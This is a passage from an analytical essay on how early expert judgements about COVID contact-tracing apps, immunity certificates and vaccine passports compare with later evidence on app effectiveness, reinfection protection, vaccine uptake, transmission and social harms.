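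The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), for which its researchers gathered evidence from 34 countries and held a workshop with experts from Europe and the United States. They found indications that some apps had worked, such as the NHS app. But they thought there was too little evidence to judge contact-tracing apps internationally, since apps in South Africa and Canada had suffered from inaccurate Bluetooth or drained batteries. They mostly blamed governments, which had launched apps without deciding what would count as success or how to measure it.

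### How the verdict of April 2020 held up

The claim that the evidence was insufficient **held**, since even Cochrane's later search found no study of a COVID app in use. The claim stopped being true for England and Wales in May 2021, when *Nature* published the first estimates. That year, AlgorithmWatch still considered the evidence from around the world contradictory, and the 2023 reviews suggest that this was fair.

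The claim that limitations and risks outweighed value **held in part**. It was right about the kind of app the British government was building in April 2020, which kept central records and missed almost all nearby iPhones. France and Australia launched apps with similar problems and got very little benefit from them. But the claim was wrong about the second NHS app, which replaced the first and, on the lowest estimate, prevented 450,000 cases and 4,600 deaths in its first year. Defending the Institute's judgement for that app would require evidence of harm on a comparable scale.

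Isolation was the largest burden the app imposed. The app warned 730 people for every death it prevented. If each of them had spent a week at home, that would be about 14 years of isolation for each life saved. The real figure was lower, because many people didn't isolate fully and, from August 2021, fully vaccinated adults no longer had to. Those 730 warnings also prevented about 100 infections and four or five hospital admissions. Many people would accept that trade-off, though the balance is closer than it might seem from the headline figure of a million cases prevented.

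Other harms are harder to weigh because nobody measured them. Nunns and colleagues looked for unintended consequences of contact tracing and found no COVID study that had reported any. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute said there was no clear evidence for weighing the benefits of these technologies against their harms, though it had weighed them in April 2020 with far less evidence. When it summarised that earlier review in its 2023 chapter on effectiveness, it mentioned the warning about missing evidence but not the judgement on risk and value.

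### What waiting would have cost

Wymant and colleagues studied a 14-week period, so their estimates average about 20,000 cases prevented a week from their model and 42,000 from their comparison of areas. At the 1.5% fatality rate that Kendall and colleagues used for the first wave of that autumn, that is roughly 300 to 640 deaths prevented a week. Each week's delay in launching the app would have led to about that many more deaths.

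The figures need several cautions:

- Using the full ranges, the cost could be as low as 8,000 cases a week or as high as 65,000.
- They are averages for an autumn when the virus was spreading fast. A week's delay in August, when there were few cases, would have cost much less.
- They would have been smaller while tests were scarce.
- They assume that everything else would have stayed the same. With more cases, ministers might have locked down sooner and prevented some of the infections that way. Kendall and colleagues did not try to model this.

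These cautions matter for judging the Institute's advice to delay an app until there was enough testing and manual tracing, both of which the government had the power to provide. Most people in England couldn't get a test until the second half of May 2020, infections were low over the summer, and the only app available didn't work on iPhones, so following that advice from April to August probably led to few extra deaths.

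A government that had waited for good evidence on the NHS app would have lost nearly all of the lives the app saved. The first such evidence came from using the app, so it would not have existed if every government had waited. The paper reporting it appeared 33 weeks after the launch. Kendall and colleagues' fatality rates were 1.5% and 1.9% for the waves before Delta, and 0.2% for Delta. At those rates, 1 million prevented cases add up to 9,600 prevented deaths only if about half of the cases, and roughly nine in ten of the deaths, came before Delta. Their pre-Delta period ended on 17 May 2021, five days after that first paper came out.

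The alternative was to launch the app and test it at the same time. The Institute recommended this in 2023, telling governments to fund evaluation from the start and build up evidence while a technology was in use. England didn't plan its launch that way. The most useful experiment, the change of settings in October 2020, was an accident, and the usage data had missing and duplicated records until version 4.1 came out on 17 December.

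Officials could have launched the app in a random half of local authorities and in the rest four weeks later. At the average weekly rates, the delay would have led to 40,000 to 85,000 extra cases, and probably fewer, since the app prevented fewer cases in its first weeks. Giving everyone the app and randomly varying the warning threshold between areas would have led to fewer extra cases. The threshold did change in October, but everywhere at once and just before a lockdown. Randomised trials were possible during the pandemic. Between April and July 2021, researchers in England randomly assigned 54,923 contacts of infected people either to isolate for ten days or to take a test every day, and found that daily testing was no worse at limiting spread. A trial of the app's settings would have needed no extra personal data, because users already entered their postcode district when they set it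 up.

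## Whether immunity could be certified

An immunity certificate lets people out because officials presume they are safe, whereas a warning from an app keeps people at home in case they have caught the virus. A mistaken warning keeps a healthy person indoors for a week or two, but a mistaken certificate could send someone with no immunity to work in a care home.

Four things had to be true for a certificate to mean much. The Ada Lovelace Institute set out the first three in April 2020. The experts it convened in February 2021 added the fourth, according to SCL's *Roll-out of digital vaccine passport not currently justified says Ada Lovelace Institute* (2021):

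- an accurate test for immunity, cheap enough for mass use;
- evidence of how long immunity lasts;
- evidence that it protects different groups of people;
- evidence that the holder is less likely to pass the virus on.

The Institute described certificate holders as people "at no risk of further infection". Neither infection nor vaccination has ever given that much protection, so the useful question is how much each lowered the risk and for how long.

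### What "no evidence" meant in April 2020

When the Institute found "no credible basis" for a certificate regime, nobody had confirmed that infection or a vaccine would give even short-term immunity. Four days later, on 24 April, the World Health Organization reached much the same view in a two-page brief, *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19* (2020). In the brief's best-known sentence, it wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies were protected from a second infection.

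According to the WHO brief, most studies had found antibodies in people who had recovered, though some people had very low levels of neutralising antibodies, which stop the virus from entering cells. No study had yet checked whether people with antibodies were less likely to catch the virus again. WHO concluded that there was too little evidence to "guarantee the accuracy" of an immunity passport. It also worried that holders would ignore public health advice and spread the virus further.

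The press mostly reported the first sentence. The Daily Beast headlined its story "WHO: ‘No Evidence’ People Who Had COVID-19 Cannot Be Reinfected" and labelled it "Bad news". On 25 April WHO tweeted that its thread about the brief had "caused some concern". It said it expected most infected people to develop antibodies that would give some protection, but did not know how much or for how long, as UN News (2020) reported.

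WHO's scientists presumably expected this the day before too, but they left it out of the brief. That week Mary Hayden, a doctor speaking for the Infectious Diseases Society of America, described the same state of knowledge in words that were harder to mistake for a finding that immunity doesn't work. She said "we do not know" whether people with antibodies could catch the virus again, and that doctors had to assume they could, according to CBS 58's *WHO says no evidence shows that having coronavirus prevents a second infection*.

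### Why a good antibody test could mislead

Even if antibodies had given perfect protection, a certificate based on an antibody test would have been unreliable in 2020, because so few people had caught the virus. Two numbers describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of previously infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of never-infected people who test negative.

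Suppose both are 95%, and a government tests 10,000 people, of whom 5% have had the virus.

1. Of the 500 people who have had it, 475 test positive.
2. Of the 9,500 who haven't, 5% test positive by mistake, which is another 475.
3. Of the 950 people who get a certificate, half have never had the virus.

In general, if *p* is the share of people who have had the virus, the share of positive results that are right is

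sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

The table applies this to a test with 95% sensitivity.

| Share who have had the virus | Positives that are right, at 95% specificity | Positives that are right, at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 75% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |
| 33% | 90% | 98% |

The first two rows are close to what researchers found that summer. *Impact of baseline SARS-CoV-2 antibody status on syndromic surveillance* reported antibodies in 3% of 4,812 Swiss health workers. In *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Antibody in Healthcare Workers in Central Pennsylvania*, Kwon, Kenyon and colleagues (2021) reported that 101 of 2,295 staff (4.4%) tested positive. Their tests were positive for 89% of people with a confirmed earlier infection.

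The Pennsylvania figures also show that laboratory tests had higher specificity than the 95% in the example. At 95%, about 5% of the uninfected staff would have tested positive, which is more than the total who did. But even if specificity was 99%, about 22 of the 101 positives were wrong, and if it was 98%, about 45 were. Officials would have had to know which figure was right before handing out certificates.

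A second test helps. If everyone who tested positive in the 95% example took another, unrelated test of the same quality, about 451 of the 475 correct positives and 24 of the 475 false ones would test positive again, so 95% of the certificates would be right. But this works only if the two tests' errors are independent. WHO pointed out that antibodies to the coronaviruses that cause common colds might trigger a false positive, and these antibodies could affect both tests.

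Researchers later found that past infection cuts the risk of catching the virus by roughly 84%. If half the certificates are wrong, the average holder's risk falls by only 42%. If holders then meet twice as many people, their average risk is 16% higher than before they had a certificate. WHO's worry that certificates could increase transmission was therefore reasonable, although nobody tested it with antibody certificates.

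Positive antibody tests became more reliable as more people gained antibodies. By March 2021, about one in three people in England had caught the virus or been vaccinated, according to *Population (Antibody) Testing for COVID-19*. By then, a positive result usually meant that a person had antibodies, but it still didn't show how well they were protected. The EU's certificate avoided this problem by relying on a recent documented infection instead of an antibody test.

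### How well infection protected people

The Institute had expected it to take nine months to learn whether immunity could last a year. The first large British result on protection came almost exactly nine months later, though it covered only five months of immunity. Public Health England's SIREN study followed hospital staff, grouped by whether they had signs of past infection. Everyone took a swab test every two weeks, with or without symptoms. A study that tests only people who feel ill can't distinguish protection against infection from protection against symptoms.

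Hall, Foulkes and colleagues reported the first results in January 2021, in *Do antibody positive healthcare workers have lower SARS-CoV-2 infection rates*. Between June and November 2020 they found 44 possible or probable reinfections among 6,614 people with a past infection, and 318 new infections among 14,173 people without one. After adjusting for age, job, region and timing, they estimated that past infection cut the risk by 83%. That estimate was probably too low, because some of the 44 may have been traces of the first infection. Only two were "probable" reinfections, and counting those alone would put protection at 99%.

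The fuller results, published in *The Lancet* that spring, covered 25,661 people up to January 2021. Those with a past infection had 7.6 new infections per 100,000 days of follow-up, compared with 57.3 for everyone else. After adjustment, their risk over seven months was 84% lower, and 93% lower for infections with symptoms, according to CIDRAP's *Previous COVID-19 may cut risk of reinfection 84%*. In a commentary, the virologist Florian Krammer judged this protection similar to or better than that of the vaccines then in use.

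SIREN's participants were mostly women of working age, so the study couldn't show whether older people had the same protection. Other evidence was mixed. In a Danish study of people tested in 2020, protection was only about 50% in those over 65, as WHO's *COVID-19 natural immunity* (2021) noted. But *Antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 protect against re-infection during outbreaks in care homes* (Jeffery-Smith, Iyanger and colleagues, 2021) estimated 96% protection after four months among residents and staff in two London homes. One of 88 people with a past infection tested positive in the second outbreak, compared with 22 of 73 without antibodies. The study was small, so the true figure could be as low as 73%. The Institute's doubt about whether immunity varied between groups **held in part**.

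Public Health England's press release, *Past COVID-19 infection provides some immunity*, warned that early evidence from the next stage of SIREN suggested some people with immunity carried high levels of virus and could still infect others. So even good protection didn't show that the fourth condition was met.

WHO replaced its April 2020 brief on 10 May 2021, after a rapid review of its own. The new brief put protection against reinfection at 80 to 90% for up to seven months, based on four large studies from Britain, the United States and Denmark. It also cautioned that antibody tests could still mislabel people and that new variants might evade immunity.

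### What Omicron changed

Variants did evade immunity from past infection. The best summary is *Past SARS-CoV-2 infection protection against re-infection* (Stein, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review by the COVID-19 Forecasting Team, an international research group. It pooled 65 studies from 19 countries, published up to September 2022. It compared people who had recovered with people who had never caught the virus, and separated the results by variant and by time since infection.

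| Protection from a past infection | Earlier variants | Omicron BA.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Against catching the virus again, on average | more than 82% | 45% |
| Against catching it again, after 40 weeks | 79% | 36% |
| Against hospital or death, after 40 weeks | 90% | 89% |

Before Omicron, protection faded slowly. Against BA.1, the first Omicron variant to spread widely, it started much lower and fell faster. The average for BA.1 is uncertain, with a range of 17 to 76%, but individual studies gave similar figures. In the Italian province of Reggio Emilia, protection fell from 92% before Omicron to 58% in January and February 2022, according to *Risk of SARS-CoV-2 reinfection by vaccination status*.

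Protection against severe illness barely changed, although only 12 studies measured it. This was excellent news for people who had recovered, but it does little to justify a certificate. A restaurant checks passes to protect its other diners, and how ill a guest might become doesn't affect them. Suppose 2% of people with no immunity have the virus on a given evening. A hall of 500 such people would have ten infected guests. If everyone there had recovered from an infection, the number would be about 1.6 at 84% protection, and 5.5 at the 45% that Stein and colleagues found against BA.1. Keeping people out of hospital is still a reason to encourage vaccination, but using it to justify certificates would take a different argument.

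Omicron infections also gave shorter protection against later Omicron infections. *Differential Patterns of Protection from Natural Infection against SARS-CoV-2 Reinfection* (Chemaitelly, Ayoub and Abu-Raddad, 2025) used national records from Qatar up to February 2024. Before Omicron, past infection gave 81% protection in the first year and 80% after that. Since Omicron, protection was 81% after three to six months but then dropped to 60%. It must have fallen further later, since the average over the whole period was 54%.

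Immunity to the 2020 virus could last a year, but by the time researchers had followed people long enough to be sure, a different variant was circulating.

### Whether vaccination showed a person's risk to others

When the Institute's experts judged vaccine passports premature in February 2021, they expected evidence on transmission to emerge. Evidence did emerge, but there was never a simple answer.

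Vaccination can reduce the risk to others in two ways. A vaccinated person may be less likely to catch the virus, and one who catches it may be less likely to pass it on. These effects multiply, so if vaccination halves both the chance of infection and the chance of passing it on, a vaccinated person poses a quarter of the risk that an unvaccinated person does.

The second effect is harder to measure. Researchers follow the contacts of infected people and compare how many catch the virus when the infected person is vaccinated and when they aren't. The table gives results from two such studies, *Effects of Second Dose of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination on Household Transmission, England* and *Differences in Transmission between SARS-CoV-2 Alpha (B.1.1.7) and Delta (B.1.617.2) Variants*. Alpha was dominant in England in early 2021 and Delta from that summer. A figure of 1 means that vaccinated cases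 infected their contacts as often as unvaccinated cases did.

| Vaccinated cases | Alpha | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| English households, two Pfizer doses | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| English households, two AstraZeneca doses | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| Close contacts in the second study | 1.05 | 0.61 |

When Delta took over, vaccinated cases became more infectious relative to unvaccinated ones in English households, but less so in the other study. That study had only 174 contacts of vaccinated people with Alpha, and the range around its estimate was 0.69 to 1.61, so the English figures for Alpha are probably more reliable. In England, vaccination also reduced infectiousness less among people who tested positive two months or more after their second dose.

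Evidence on the first effect was more consistent, though estimates of its size varied. In the contact study, vaccinated adults were about 62% less likely to catch either variant. *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 during indoor clubbing events* reports a British household study of Delta in which 25% of vaccinated contacts were infected, against 38% of unvaccinated ones. That is a reduction of only about a third, perhaps because people who live together are exposed for so long.

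Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall risk. Under Alpha, a vaccinated person posed 7% to 40% of an unvaccinated person's risk to others. Under Delta, the range was 23% to 70%, depending on the vaccine and the study. These ranges combine results from different places, so their exact limits don't mean much. But vaccination did lower the average risk, so by mid-2021 a vaccine certificate was evidence that a person posed less risk on average. A venue still couldn't tell where a particular guest fell in the range, since that depended on the vaccine, the variant and the time since the second dose.

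Omicron made the certificate much less informative. Stein and colleagues found that two doses of an mRNA vaccine (the type Pfizer and Moderna make) protected no better than a past infection, including against BA.1. If so, two doses prevented at most about 45% of BA.1 infections, and at most about 36% after 40 weeks. The household studies above ended before Omicron, so we can't tell from them whether vaccinated people who caught it were less likely to pass it on. If they were just as likely to, a vaccinated guest would have posed at least about 55% of an unvaccinated guest's risk.

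Their comparison also raises the question of whether it was fair to treat recovered and vaccinated people differently. The EU accepted proof of recovery, while the United States turned away unvaccinated foreign travellers even if they had recently recovered. Stein and colleagues thought the evidence supported treating the two groups alike. That seems right on protection alone, though people who gained immunity through infection had run a much greater risk to get it.

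### The same doubts at three dates

The reviewers' claims accurately described the research of their day, but people go on repeating such claims after the evidence has changed. The table scores each doubt behind those claims against the virus circulating at three later dates, using what researchers have since learned.

| Doubt | Mid-2021 (Alpha and Delta) | Early 2022 (Omicron BA.1) | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
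| Recovered people may not be protected from a second infection | **Failed**: protection was 80 to 90% | **Held in part**: about 45% | **Held in part**: good for some months, then fades |
| Protection may not last a year | **Failed**: still about 80% after a year in Qatar | **Held**: 36% after 40 weeks | **Held** |
| A positive antibody test can't show who is safe | **Held in part**: most positives were right, but nobody knew what level protected | **Held**: antibodies to older variants were a poor guide | **Held**: nearly everyone would test positive |
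| Vaccination status doesn't clearly show a person's risk to others | **Held in part**: lower on average, by an uncertain amount | **Held** | **Held**, on thinner evidence |

Protection after infection is the clearest reversal. WHO's sentence was no longer true by June 2021, when several large studies had found strong protection. Six months later the practical advice not to treat recovered people as safe was sound again, this time because researchers had measured the protection and found it weak.

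The scores for "now" are the least certain. The Qatari data end in February 2024, and the comparison of vaccines with past infection covers two doses, which most people had years ago. These figures will also be hard to improve, because studies of protection need a comparison group of people who have neither caught the virus nor had a vaccine, and few such people are left.

WHO had set its April 2020 brief to expire after one year and promised to update it when new evidence appeared. WHO published the replacement 16 days after the expiry date and nearly four months after the first SIREN results. Its website for Timor-Leste still carries a summary of the old brief, including the "no evidence" sentence, with no notice that a newer one exists.

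## What COVID certificates did once they were introduced

By mid-2021 a certificate showed that its holder posed less risk to others on average, but after Omicron arrived it was much weaker evidence of this. Certificates could help by keeping infectious people out of venues, by giving people a reason to get vaccinated, or by allowing governments to open places they would otherwise have kept shut. For example, a certificate requirement could persuade a young person to get a first dose to enter a nightclub, even if it did nothing to stop infections there.

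The early reviews concentrated on the first of these effects. The experts convened by the Ada Lovelace Institute in February 2021 rejected vaccine passports because vaccination status did not clearly show a person's risk to others. The Institute's April 2020 review had also considered reopening workplaces, but there was not yet a vaccine to encourage people to take. The effect on vaccination got little attention for a long time. In July 2022, Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues wrote in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* that researchers had only recently begun to consider it.

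### What the surveys predicted

One early review, *Behavioural responses to Covid-19 health certification* (Drury, Mao and colleagues, 2021), did cover whether certificates would change how many people got vaccinated. The reviewers searched four databases of published papers, four of preprints and the websites of polling companies, finishing in December 2020. They kept 33 studies, mostly surveys, and rated only three as good quality. In all the COVID studies, people said what they would do in an imagined situation, because certificates had not been introduced yet.

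They concluded that certificates or mandates "would not increase vaccination rates and might even reduce them". They were milder in the abstract, writing that people's intentions varied with what a pass would let them do, and that people who saw a vaccination as compulsory might be unwilling to accept a later one.

Much of the support for the stronger version came from studies of compulsion. In two German experiments, people who read that a vaccination was compulsory became angry and were then less willing to accept a different, voluntary one. In a survey of 13,426 people in 19 countries, 71% said they would probably take a COVID vaccine, but only 61% if their employer recommended it. But in a British poll in the same review, 35% of people who did not want the vaccine said they would have it if that allowed them to holiday abroad, 28% for sport or music events and 19% for the pub. Of this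 evidence, the poll most closely matched the passes that governments later introduced.

A large UK survey from 2021, *The potential impact of vaccine passports on inclination to accept COVID-19 vaccinations*, also found that passports would, on balance, make undecided people less inclined to get vaccinated. The paper cautions that inclination is not the same as uptake, and that the survey could not show whether passports would lead anyone to refuse vaccination.

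Drury and colleagues published their review in June 2021, six months after their search ended. By then, Israel had been running its Green Pass for several months. They knew their evidence was thin and asked governments to build an evaluation into any scheme from the start.

### What happened to vaccination

The first measurement came from Melinda Mills, who had co-written the Royal Society's criteria for vaccine passports, and her Oxford colleague Tobias Rüttenauer. *The impact of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake* (Mills and Ruettenauer, 2021) studied six countries that began requiring certificates in public places between April and September 2021. It used synthetic control, which compares each country with a weighted mixture of countries that did not adopt the policy. Suppose a mixture of 60% Belgium and 40% Spain had closely tracked France's daily vaccinations until the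 summer. If that mixture then gave 5,000 doses per million people on an August day and France gave 8,000, the estimated effect of the certificate is 3,000 doses per million that day. The real mixtures also had to resemble the country in characteristics such as age, wealth, infections and the restrictions in force.

The final results appeared in *The Lancet Public Health* that December. According to the University of Oxford's *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* (2021), certificates led to about 24 extra doses per 100 people in Israel, 13 in France, 7 in Italy and 6 in Switzerland, all countries where vaccination had been lagging. There was no significant effect in Germany, where uptake was already average or higher, or in Denmark, which had introduced its pass early in 2021, when it had few doses to give.

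The extra vaccinations began about 20 days before a certificate took effect and continued for about 40 days afterwards. People under 30 responded most. When Switzerland required a pass only for nightclubs and events with more than 1,000 people, uptake rose mainly among people under 20. Once it extended the rule to all restaurants and bars, uptake also rose among people in their thirties and forties. This is what one would expect if people were getting vaccinated to go to particular places.

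There are reasons for caution about the exact figures. The French estimate more than tripled between the October preprint and the published paper, from about 37,000 extra doses per million people to 128,000, while the Israeli one barely changed. The team also counted doses, so anyone who had two within the period was counted twice. In Israel, the effect was smaller when they counted only first doses. Governments often brought in certificates because infections were rising, and the rise itself may have frightened people into getting vaccinated, though matching on earlier case numbers should have removed some of that effect.

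A Canadian comparison helps with this last problem. The ten provinces announced their passes at different times, from early August 2021 in Quebec to late September in Prince Edward Island. Alexander Karaivanov, Hitoshi Shigeoka and two colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in vaccinations in provinces that had announced a pass with the change over the same weeks in provinces that hadn't yet. Uptake rose after the announcements, and Shigeoka was surprised by how much of the rise came before the rules took effect, according to the University of Tokyo's *The mandate effect* (2022). A nationwide scare about the virus would have affected all the provinces at once, so it can't easily explain a rise that followed ten different dates.

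Oliu-Barton and colleagues used a third method for France, Germany and Italy. They fitted a curve that economists use to model the spread of new products, in which some people adopt an innovation on their own and others copy them. They then extended the curve past the announcement to estimate how many people would have had a first dose without certificates. In France, 54% of people had had a first dose when the government announced the pass in July, and 78% had by the end of the year. The team estimated that 65% would have without the certificate, and attributed the other 13 percentage points to it.

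The table sets out the three teams' estimates of the gain, in percentage points of the population except in the first column.

| | Synthetic control, to 40 days after the start (doses per 100 people) | Time series by Karaivanov's team, to 31 October 2021 | Adoption curve, to the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12.8 | 8 | 13.0 |
| Italy | 6.6 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Germany | 2.5 (could be zero) | 4.7 | 6.2 |

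The estimates cover different periods, and the last column includes the effect of later extensions of the certificates to workplaces. The highest estimate for Italy is nearly twice the lowest. But all three methods give a positive figure for every country, and Germany's gain was the smallest each time.

Later syntheses also mostly link certificates to higher vaccine uptake. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Zhu, Serhan and colleagues, 2023) found 16 studies, of which 12 linked certificates to higher uptake, three had mixed or insignificant results and one found a decrease. The study that found a decrease was a survey in Russia, where people distrusted the QR codes on the passes. Yet *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, which counted doses given in eight countries, found its largest gain in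 Russia, at up to 117,617 extra doses per million people a month. The dose counts are probably more reliable than the survey.

*Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* (Natalia, Delporte and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 45 studies and found the same split. Studies of what people intended to do had mixed results, while studies of what they did were consistently favourable. Passes had little effect on people firmly opposed to vaccines, but they seem to have worked on people who hadn't got round to being vaccinated or who saw little risk to themselves. The anger in the surveys was real, but much of it may have come from people who were not going to get vaccinated anyway.

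Critics accept that uptake rose, but *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 vaccine policy* (Bardosh, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2022) points out that the gains were largest among people under 30, who had little to fear from the virus. That is a fair objection to a policy defended as a way of saving lives, though older people responded too. Oliu-Barton and colleagues attributed 8.9 percentage points of uptake among the over-60s to the certificate in France, and 4.4 points in Italy.

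### Deaths, hospitals and the economy

Oliu-Barton and colleagues then estimated how many more people would have died or gone into hospital by the end of 2021 without the extra vaccinations. They assumed that one dose prevented 81% of severe outcomes and two doses 92%.

| | Deaths prevented | Hospital admissions prevented | GDP loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3,979 | 32,065 | €6.0 billion |
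| Italy | 1,331 | 8,735 | €2.1 billion |
| Germany | 1,133 (could be zero) | 5,229 (could be zero) | €1.4 billion |

In France, 13 percentage points is about 8.8 million people, so the certificate persuaded roughly 2,200 people to get vaccinated for each death it prevented in those months. The estimate of deaths prevented leaves out any infections that the vaccinated people did not pass on, which makes it lower. But it also depends on the adoption curve correctly projecting vaccination without the certificate. The curve assumes that no outside shock changed people's minds, and the Delta variant was spreading that summer. The team checked the curve against a synthetic control until the end of September and got consistent results, but warned that they could not directly infer that the certificates had caused the rise.

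The economic figures are less certain. The team measured how weekly GDP changed across many countries a month after vaccination rose, and found a gain of about 0.05 percentage points of GDP for each additional percentage point of the population vaccinated. They then applied that rate to the extra vaccinations. This leaves out restaurants' losses from turning customers away and the cost of checking everyone at the door. Governments also had to pay for the systems. Bardosh and colleagues report $1 billion pledged in Canada and more than $27 million for New York State's app.

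Whether certificates allowed places to open is a separate question that depends on what ministers would have done without them. The strongest case that they did is France. At the end of 2021 it had 52 COVID patients per million people in intensive care, and Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated that without certificates it would have had 76. The figure was 75 when the government announced its third lockdown in March 2021, so the pass may well have spared France another lockdown, if ministers would have responded the same way again. Italy's intensive care numbers would have stayed well below their earlier lockdown levels even without a pass, and Germany brought in stricter measures despite having one.

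*More Convergence on Coercion* (Attwell and Hannah, 2026) reports that policymakers in rich and developing countries often used vaccine requirements to reopen their economies, giving vaccinated people back freedoms that everyone had lost. An early review that examined only whether a pass reliably identified safe people would have missed much of the reason governments wanted one.

### Infections in venues

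Very few researchers measured whether passes kept the virus out of venues. Of the 45 studies that Natalia and colleagues reviewed, only seven dealt with transmission, and three of those were mathematical models. Some of the models assumed that pass holders were never infectious, so they could not test whether passes kept the virus out.

The four observational studies are a mixed group:

- **Girona, Spain.** People who attended events that required a pass had slightly fewer infections over the next two weeks than people who didn't attend, but the difference was not statistically significant.
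- **Hawaii.** Counties that required a pass had significantly lower rates of new cases than counties that didn't.
- **US colleges.** Vaccine mandates for students went with about 1,470 fewer cases per 100,000 students, though the range ran from 132 to 2,813. These were mandates, which do more than a pass for an evening out.
- **The Euro 2020 football championship.** Cases rose in host cities and elsewhere afterwards. Fans had also gathered in streets, squares and bars, where nobody checked passes.

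The apparently reassuring Girona result compares people who went out with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the pass helped. To find that out, researchers would have had to compare events that checked passes with similar events that didn't. Natalia and colleagues concluded that passes reduced transmission to some extent. That seems a little generous given the studies they had, though they acknowledged that the evidence was limited and that other measures were in force at the same time.

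The four UK nations provided a rougher test because they introduced certificates at different times. Wales and Scotland began in October 2021 with nightclubs and large events. Wales added cinemas, theatres and concert halls in November, and Northern Ireland started at the end of that month, including pubs and restaurants. England followed on 15 December. *The impact of COVID-19 certification mandates on the number of cases* (López-Güell, Prats-Uribe and colleagues, 2023) used difference-in-differences to compare the other three nations with England before it introduced certificates.

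After certificates came in, Northern Ireland had about 10 fewer daily cases per 100,000 people than the comparison predicted, and Wales had about 8 fewer after its November extension. The first, narrower Welsh scheme had no detectable effect on cases. In Scotland cases appeared to rise, but Scottish and English trends had differed too much beforehand for the comparison to be valid. In England, certificates did not stop cases or hospital admissions from rising in December, when Omicron was taking over.

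López-Güell and colleagues concluded that certificates reduced transmission under Delta but lost their effect under Omicron. The Omicron finding fits the research on immunity, since two doses gave little protection against catching that variant. The Delta finding is less certain. For example, if Omicron took off sooner in England than in Northern Ireland, that could produce much of the Northern Irish result even if the pass had no effect. The team also acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of certificates from that of other measures in the same weeks, or the effect of checks at the door from that of increased vaccination.

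The international comparison was also inconclusive. According to the University of Oxford, after certificates were introduced, cases fell in France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland and rose in Israel and Denmark, relative to the control countries. Mills and Ruettenauer considered the effect on infections too difficult to assess with the data they had.

Attwell and Hannah cite a comparison of nine European countries which found that officials had overstated how well certificates were likely to prevent the spread of the virus. The evidence supports at most a modest reduction in spread under Delta, and at least some of that reduction probably came from higher vaccination.

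### People shut out

Bardosh and colleagues made the fullest case against the policy. They argued that certificates and mandates were likely to do more harm than good by stigmatising unvaccinated people, dividing societies and reducing trust in health authorities. They presented this as a set of hypotheses, supported by surveys, news reports and a few experiments. They also grouped venue passes together with job dismissals, fines and lockdowns for the unvaccinated, so evidence of harm from the harshest measures may not apply to a cinema pass.

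The most direct harm was exclusion, and some groups were excluded more than others. Drury and colleagues had warned that passes would exclude poorer people and ethnic minorities more often because they were less likely to get tested or vaccinated. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics had said much the same about immunity certificates in 2020. Bardosh and colleagues cite reports that Bedouin and Palestinian communities struggled to get Israel's pass even when they had been vaccinated.

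Two defences of the passes seem strong. Many schemes accepted a recent negative test, so unvaccinated people could still get in, though testing took time and perhaps money. And where the alternative was to close the venue, unvaccinated people would have been kept out anyway. But both defences fail where a government dropped the test option or kept the pass after the pressure on hospitals had eased. According to Attwell and Hannah, governments in Australia, Europe and Asia often did without the test option or abandoned it. Keeping it reduced controversy but may also have weakened the incentive to get vaccinated, so governments probably couldn't combine a strong push towards vaccination with a mild form of exclusion.

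Losing a job does much more harm than missing a concert. In an American survey from October 2021, 37% of unvaccinated workers said they would leave if their employer required vaccination or weekly tests, and 70% said they would leave if there was no test option. These are stated intentions, and the vaccination surveys give good reason to doubt that so many people would really have resigned. Still, Quebec dropped a planned mandate for health workers because it feared losing 14,000 unvaccinated staff.

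### Protest and trust

The protests did happen. Bardosh and colleagues describe months of unrest over vaccine passports in the French territories of Martinique and Guadeloupe, and the lorry drivers' convoy that occupied streets outside Canada's parliament in early 2022. The convoy began over a rule for unvaccinated drivers crossing the border. Austria suspended a general vaccine mandate six days before police were due to start issuing fines, partly because of street protests. Most of these conflicts were about more than restaurant passes. Many people also supported the policies, so the size of a protest is a poor guide to public opinion.

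Loss of trust would matter more in the long run, since it could lead people to refuse other vaccines. The theory is that people who feel that a rule threatens their freedom resist it in order to get that freedom back, which psychologists call reactance. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* (2023) explains why passports are especially likely to provoke this, because they directly control what people can do. A few studies have tested the idea on COVID passes:

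- In Denmark, the return of the pass in late 2021 increased distrust among unvaccinated people, according to a study that Bardosh and colleagues cite.
- In France, another study they cite linked the pass to more vaccinations, but fewer among the most vulnerable people, and it did not make people less hesitant about vaccines. Some of the newly vaccinated had apparently given in without being convinced.
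- In England, *An online RCT on behavioural expectations effects of COVID-19 certification policies* (2023) randomly assigned people to different types of certificate. The type made no difference to whether they expected to have their next COVID vaccine or a flu vaccine, including among people the trial classed as hesitant.

The English trial, the only randomised test of the three, found no sign of a backlash. But it measured expectations, which had already misled reviewers about vaccination, and it classed people with two or fewer doses as hesitant, which would include many who were just late for a booster. The Danish finding shows a real harm, but it concerns distrust among people who were already refusing vaccination and doesn't show that the general public lost trust.

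Drury and colleagues also warned that certificate holders would feel safe and become careless. In a British experiment that predated the trial described above, 61% of people who imagined getting a negative test said they would fully follow the official guidance, compared with 56% of those who imagined also getting a certificate. The later trial found no difference in expected precautions between its certificate conditions. Nobody seems to have tracked how real pass holders behaved, and Natalia and colleagues left the question out of their review.

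### Travel rules and deliberate infection

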